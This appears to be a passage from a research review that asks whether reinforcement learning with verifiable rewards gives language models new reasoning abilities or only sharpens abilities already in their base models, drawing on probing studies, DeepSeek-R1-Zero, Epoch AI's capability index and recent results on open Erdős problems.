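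Bangera and Gupta measured the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random corrupted example above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For the added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 over all 13 checkpoints, a range about as wide as the uncertainty in a single measurement. It was similarly flat for two other kinds of error. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the intermediate steps. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not how it represents a mistake internally.

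The flat result is convincing for this model and these errors, but accuracy with one attempt rose by only 3.3 points, from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. The first checkpoint comes at step 200, and in several of the experiments above, much of the improvement had happened by then. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned. In a second set of measurements with more examples, probes at the best layer reached an average AUROC of 0.983, so error detection could hardly improve. A model that already represents an error almost perfectly could still learn to correct it more often, and a probe for the error would not detect this.

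Bangera and Gupta also report that coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, or from 121 to 124 of the 128 problems. They say this proves that the knowledge was there from the start. Three problems are too few to show that coverage expanded, though there is no sign of the decline that Yue and colleagues saw in larger models. High coverage at step 200 also can't show what the first 200 steps contributed.

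### What would count as a new mechanism

These studies disagree partly because "new mechanism" has no fixed meaning. Under a broad definition, any internal change that causes new behaviour counts, so all successful fine-tuning, including RLHF, creates new mechanisms. A narrower definition counts only a component with no counterpart in the base model. Almost no fine-tuning creates one, because it adjusts the strength of existing connections without changing the architecture.

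It would be more useful to define a new capability as a causal connection between representations, one that the base model lacks or has only in a form too weak to affect what it writes. Researchers could test for such a connection in three ways. Disabling it in the trained model should remove the new ability and leave others intact. Prompting or steering the base model should fail to produce the ability, and adding the connection to the base model should produce it.

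By this standard, backtracking in the distilled Llama model is the most promising case, because steering failed in the base model and worked after training. But Ward and colleagues did not isolate the connection itself, so nobody has yet disabled or transplanted it. Ablating the emergent heads gave mixed results on the first test. The evidence for the 13 features is a change in a score over time, which is not a causal test. The hybrid experiments suggest that RL-trained models depend much less on such new connections than distilled ones do, though the trained model was present throughout.

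Settling the dispute also requires a comparison with earlier fine-tuning, and these studies offer very little of one. None of them measures what RLHF changes in the same way, although Venhoff and colleagues suggest that their method could be applied to instruction following and alignment. The closest comparison comes from Meng and colleagues, who find that SFT changes far more of a model's predictions than RLVR does. If "different in kind" means a more extensive change inside the network, the description fits RLVR less well than SFT, the older method.

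Small models with known training would make a better test. In the model that learned to combine string functions, researchers could look for the connection that passes one function's result to the next, then check whether the starting model already had it.

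## Evidence from large-scale reasoning models

Most of the experiments above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and few ran reinforcement learning for long. The reasoning models that people use are much larger and have had far more reinforcement learning. Some have proved mathematical statements that nobody had proved before, which no small model in these studies came close to doing. But the larger models' results are harder to interpret, because developers changed many other things along with the reinforcement learning, and outsiders can rarely sample the base models.

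### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025, and *Nature* published the paper that September. Later models have overtaken it, but its training remains one of the best-documented large runs. The team applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts gave 86.7 per cent. Responses grew steadily longer during training, although the reward covered only correctness and format.

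Very different base models could produce the starting score of 15.6 per cent. A model that solved each of the 30 problems about one time in six would solve practically all of them within 128 attempts, so sharpening could explain the whole gain. A model that always solved the same five problems and never the others would score about the same, but sharpening could explain hardly any of the gain. The training curve shows only pass@1, so it can't distinguish these cases.

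Some of the improvement depended on longer traces. When the team doubled the limit on trace length at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. A trace that hit the limit before reaching an answer earned no reward for correctness, so the old limit had probably discouraged long solutions that would have succeeded.

The team's other model, R1, started from the same base model but first had SFT on a few thousand conversational traces. That stage alone raised its AIME 2024 score to 59.0 per cent, a gain about 70 per cent as large as R1-Zero's. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0, and the remaining stages raised it to 79.8. The team already had R1-Zero when it prepared the traces, so SFT may have taught R1 some of what R1-Zero had learned through reinforcement learning. Still, a small amount of SFT brought out most of the improvement in a very large model, much as it did for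 the 32B models in *LIMO* and *s1*.

### Did reflection emerge?

In the DeepSeek team's most famous example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares the equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The team also reports that the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections during training, and interprets this as a sign of a new way of reasoning.

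The trace is an unconvincing example of insight. In the part of the second attempt that the paper prints, the model squares the same equation and gets √(a + x) = a − x², a rearrangement of what it already had. This shows that the model started over, but not that it had found a mistake or a better idea.

Sceptics reply that base models already write such passages, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges much of this. According to its appendix, the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had seen many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. This exposure, the appendix says, lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then identify and strengthen the good ones. That explanation is very close to the same-shaping account, although the paper's introduction refers to novel reasoning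 capabilities.

The way GRPO works supports the same conclusion, because it can strengthen a "wait" only if one of the sampled traces contains it. The first ones must therefore have come from the base model or from a version that training had changed only a little. Reinforcement learning could still have taught the model when to stop and check, and how to use what it found. Counting how often "wait" appears doesn't measure either skill. A better test would plant errors in partial solutions and compare how often the base and trained models correct them.

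Reflection emerged in R1-Zero in the sense that nobody gave the model examples of it during reinforcement learning or rewarded it directly. This is weak evidence that the behaviour was new to the model.

### How the gains grow with compute

Before R1-Zero, the main public evidence about large-scale training was a pair of charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in September 2024. One shows accuracy on AIME rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other with the time the model spends on each question. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps along the axis multiply compute by the same factor.

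Sharpening can also produce the steady rise with training that people sometimes take as a sign that the model keeps acquiring new abilities. Suppose the base model's success rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 and 1 in 100,000. With ten attempts per problem, training will mostly find successes on problems with rates above 1 in 10. With a hundred attempts, it will also reach those with rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, which are another fifth of the problems. If training makes every problem it reaches reliable, and the test problems resemble the training problems, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points each time compute grows tenfold. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, this is a straight line, even though the base model could already produce every solution.

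Developers also can't use the two charts to work out which kind of compute is better value for money. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that the charts' horizontal axes probably cover very different amounts of compute. A company can spend many millions of dollars on training once, but not on every question.

Outsiders have only rough estimates of how much reinforcement learning later models received. In the data notes to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that R1's later training used about 19 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. It estimates about 10 per cent for o3's reinforcement learning and between 10 and 100 per cent for Grok 4's. For Kimi K2 Thinking's additional training, it assumes a range of 1 to 100 per cent.

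Raschka adds that, according to OpenAI staff, o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. If this refers to reinforcement learning, and the two models had similar pretraining, reinforcement learning was about 1 per cent of o1's training compute. A tenfold increase from that level adds only 9 per cent to total training compute, the next adds 82 per cent, and the one after that makes the total 5.5 times as large. Part of the rapid early progress may therefore reflect how little extra compute it took to scale up a stage that had been very small, regardless of what that stage did to the model.

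### The acceleration in Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope rose by roughly 90 per cent at the April 2024 break, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, "seemingly driven by reasoning models".

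The timing doesn't match that explanation well. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90 per cent interval for the break, which runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, so the exact date shouldn't be relied on heavily.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI separates the two kinds of model and finds that the overall record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But the 6-point figure is an average over two quite different periods. The best score among these models rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 5.1 points in the five and a half months to September 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.7. Developers outside OpenAI could hardly have learned from o1's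 traces by then. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but something besides reasoning training also seems to have sped up progress in 2024.

Pairs of models with the same base give a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek-V3, the chat version of R1's base model, scores 133.1 on the index, and R1 scores 139.7. Of the Qwen3-235B-A22B versions released in July 2025, the instruction-tuned model scores 139.0 and the reasoning model scores 144.8. In both pairs the difference is about 6 points, as much as models without reasoning training gained in an average year.

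The effect is large, and it comes from models far bigger than those in most of the controlled studies. However, the reasoning models write much longer responses, so the difference includes the benefit of extra computation. Some of the difference may not require a reasoning model. DeepSeek's updated V3 of March 2025 scored 137.1, closing 60 per cent of the gap to R1, though DeepSeek may have trained it on R1's traces.

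### Problems without a known solution

A model may score well on a benchmark because it has seen the answers. Open problems in mathematics seem to rule this out, provided they really are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

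Bloom later helped build a much better test, which Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. He chose 68 problems that he considered difficult and important, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

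Epoch AI then ran Astra many more times, with larger budgets and various changes to the setup. The extra attempts don't count towards the benchmark score. Together with the benchmark run, at a total cost of over $220,000, they give a rough idea of how reliable the model was:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
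| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| The other 63 | unsolved | 0 of 172 |

Astra usually succeeded in a good share of its attempts at the problems it solved at least once. Most of the unsolved problems had only two to five attempts each, which is too few to say much. After three failures in a row, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

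OpenAI has made much larger claims. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most followed one fixed procedure, which used about as much compute as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of work. The exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture.

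Mathematicians have checked only part of this material. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people must judge whether the result is new and whether the formal statement is the right one. An independent advisory group helped OpenAI plan the release but has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

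OpenAI also says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can reproduce the results with the model (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

At least some of the work concerns problems that OpenAI didn't choose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Bloom's list by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release.

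### What solving an open problem excludes

A verified proof of an open problem avoids two difficulties that affected the studies of small models. The model can't have memorised the solution, because nobody had written one. Epoch AI notes that the models it tested have published training cut-offs no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. The model also can't have guessed the answer, as it might on AIME, because Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. These results therefore can't be explained in the same way as the gains on MATH-500 from random rewards.

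Neither point shows which stage of training produced the ability. A new proof may combine techniques that all appear in the pretraining data, and the base model might already have had a small chance of combining them. GPT-6 Astra differs from earlier models in both its pretraining and its reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't published results that separate their effects.

The tools also changed. In Epoch's test, Astra could run programs, use a computer algebra system, delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It could also keep checking its proofs in Lean until one passed. A single scored attempt can therefore contain many smaller attempts, with Lean identifying one that works without error. A model with a low chance of finding each step can still succeed this way, so a high success rate for the whole system doesn't imply a high success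 rate for one trace.

### Whether the small-model limits still apply

There is a reasonable argument that large-scale training may avoid these limits. The clearest losses of coverage occurred when researchers trained repeatedly on a few thousand problems, many of which the model could already solve. R1-Zero's training run made only 1.6 passes through its data, which contained about 208,000 questions, calculated from 32 questions per step. Training on each question only once or twice gives a model less opportunity to settle on a single solution.

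A large run can also keep supplying harder problems as the model improves, which the experiments with artificial word problems suggest is helpful. Small gains on many skills can then compound over a long proof. ProRL's claims about the benefits of longer and more varied training are consistent with this.

One argument against a new capability is that more compute doesn't change the learning rule. Standard GRPO still learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Transfer from easier problems can get around this, but results on the artificial tasks suggest that it works when the easier problems share the right components and fails when a problem needs an unfamiliar idea. Base models have also improved, and newer ones were probably trained on many reasoning traces from the web, as DeepSeek-V3-Base was. If a base model already has more ability to draw out, the same reinforcement learning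 can produce better results in 2026 than in 2024.

The first argument gives good reason not to assume that the small models' loss of coverage will also occur in large models. It doesn't establish that large models can do more than their base models could, and neither do the mathematical results, because they provide no information about the base models.

### The missing measurement

The most useful experiment would be to sample a frontier base model thousands of times on the same problems as its trained version, with the same tools and the same number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* does roughly half of this for an earlier generation of models. It pools 32 runs of GPT-5 with runs of other trained models and estimates that even together they would level off below 70 per cent of the benchmark, but it includes no base model for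 comparison.

Astra proved Problem 126 in four attempts out of four, so its success rate is above about 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the base model failed all 1,024 attempts in the full test, its rate would be below 0.3 per cent, and the problem would count as newly solvable by the standards of both Wang et al. and Yue et al. If the base model succeeded several times, the result would favour sharpening, even for a problem that no mathematician had solved.

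The test would cost about $21 million for each model, at $300 per attempt and 1,024 attempts at each of the 68 problems. It would also be hard to make fair, because a base model would need worked examples in its prompt, or a little SFT, before it could use Lean at all. A developer could start with the five problems that Astra solved, and include versions saved after each stage of training. Without those versions, the comparison would count any gains from mid-training and SFT as gains from reinforcement learning. A version trained only with RLHF would show whether the older method produces any similar gain.

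For closed models, only the developers can do this. Outsiders could run a smaller version on DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, since DeepSeek has published the weights of both. They could use the 30 problems from AIME 2025, which took place after V3's release. Making 1,024 attempts at each problem would take about 500 million tokens per model if every attempt ran to the 16,384-token limit that Yue and colleagues used. By the usual rule of two operations per active parameter for each token, that is roughly 1/90,000 of the compute used to pretrain V3. Someone would still have to check the rare correct answers for lucky guesses.
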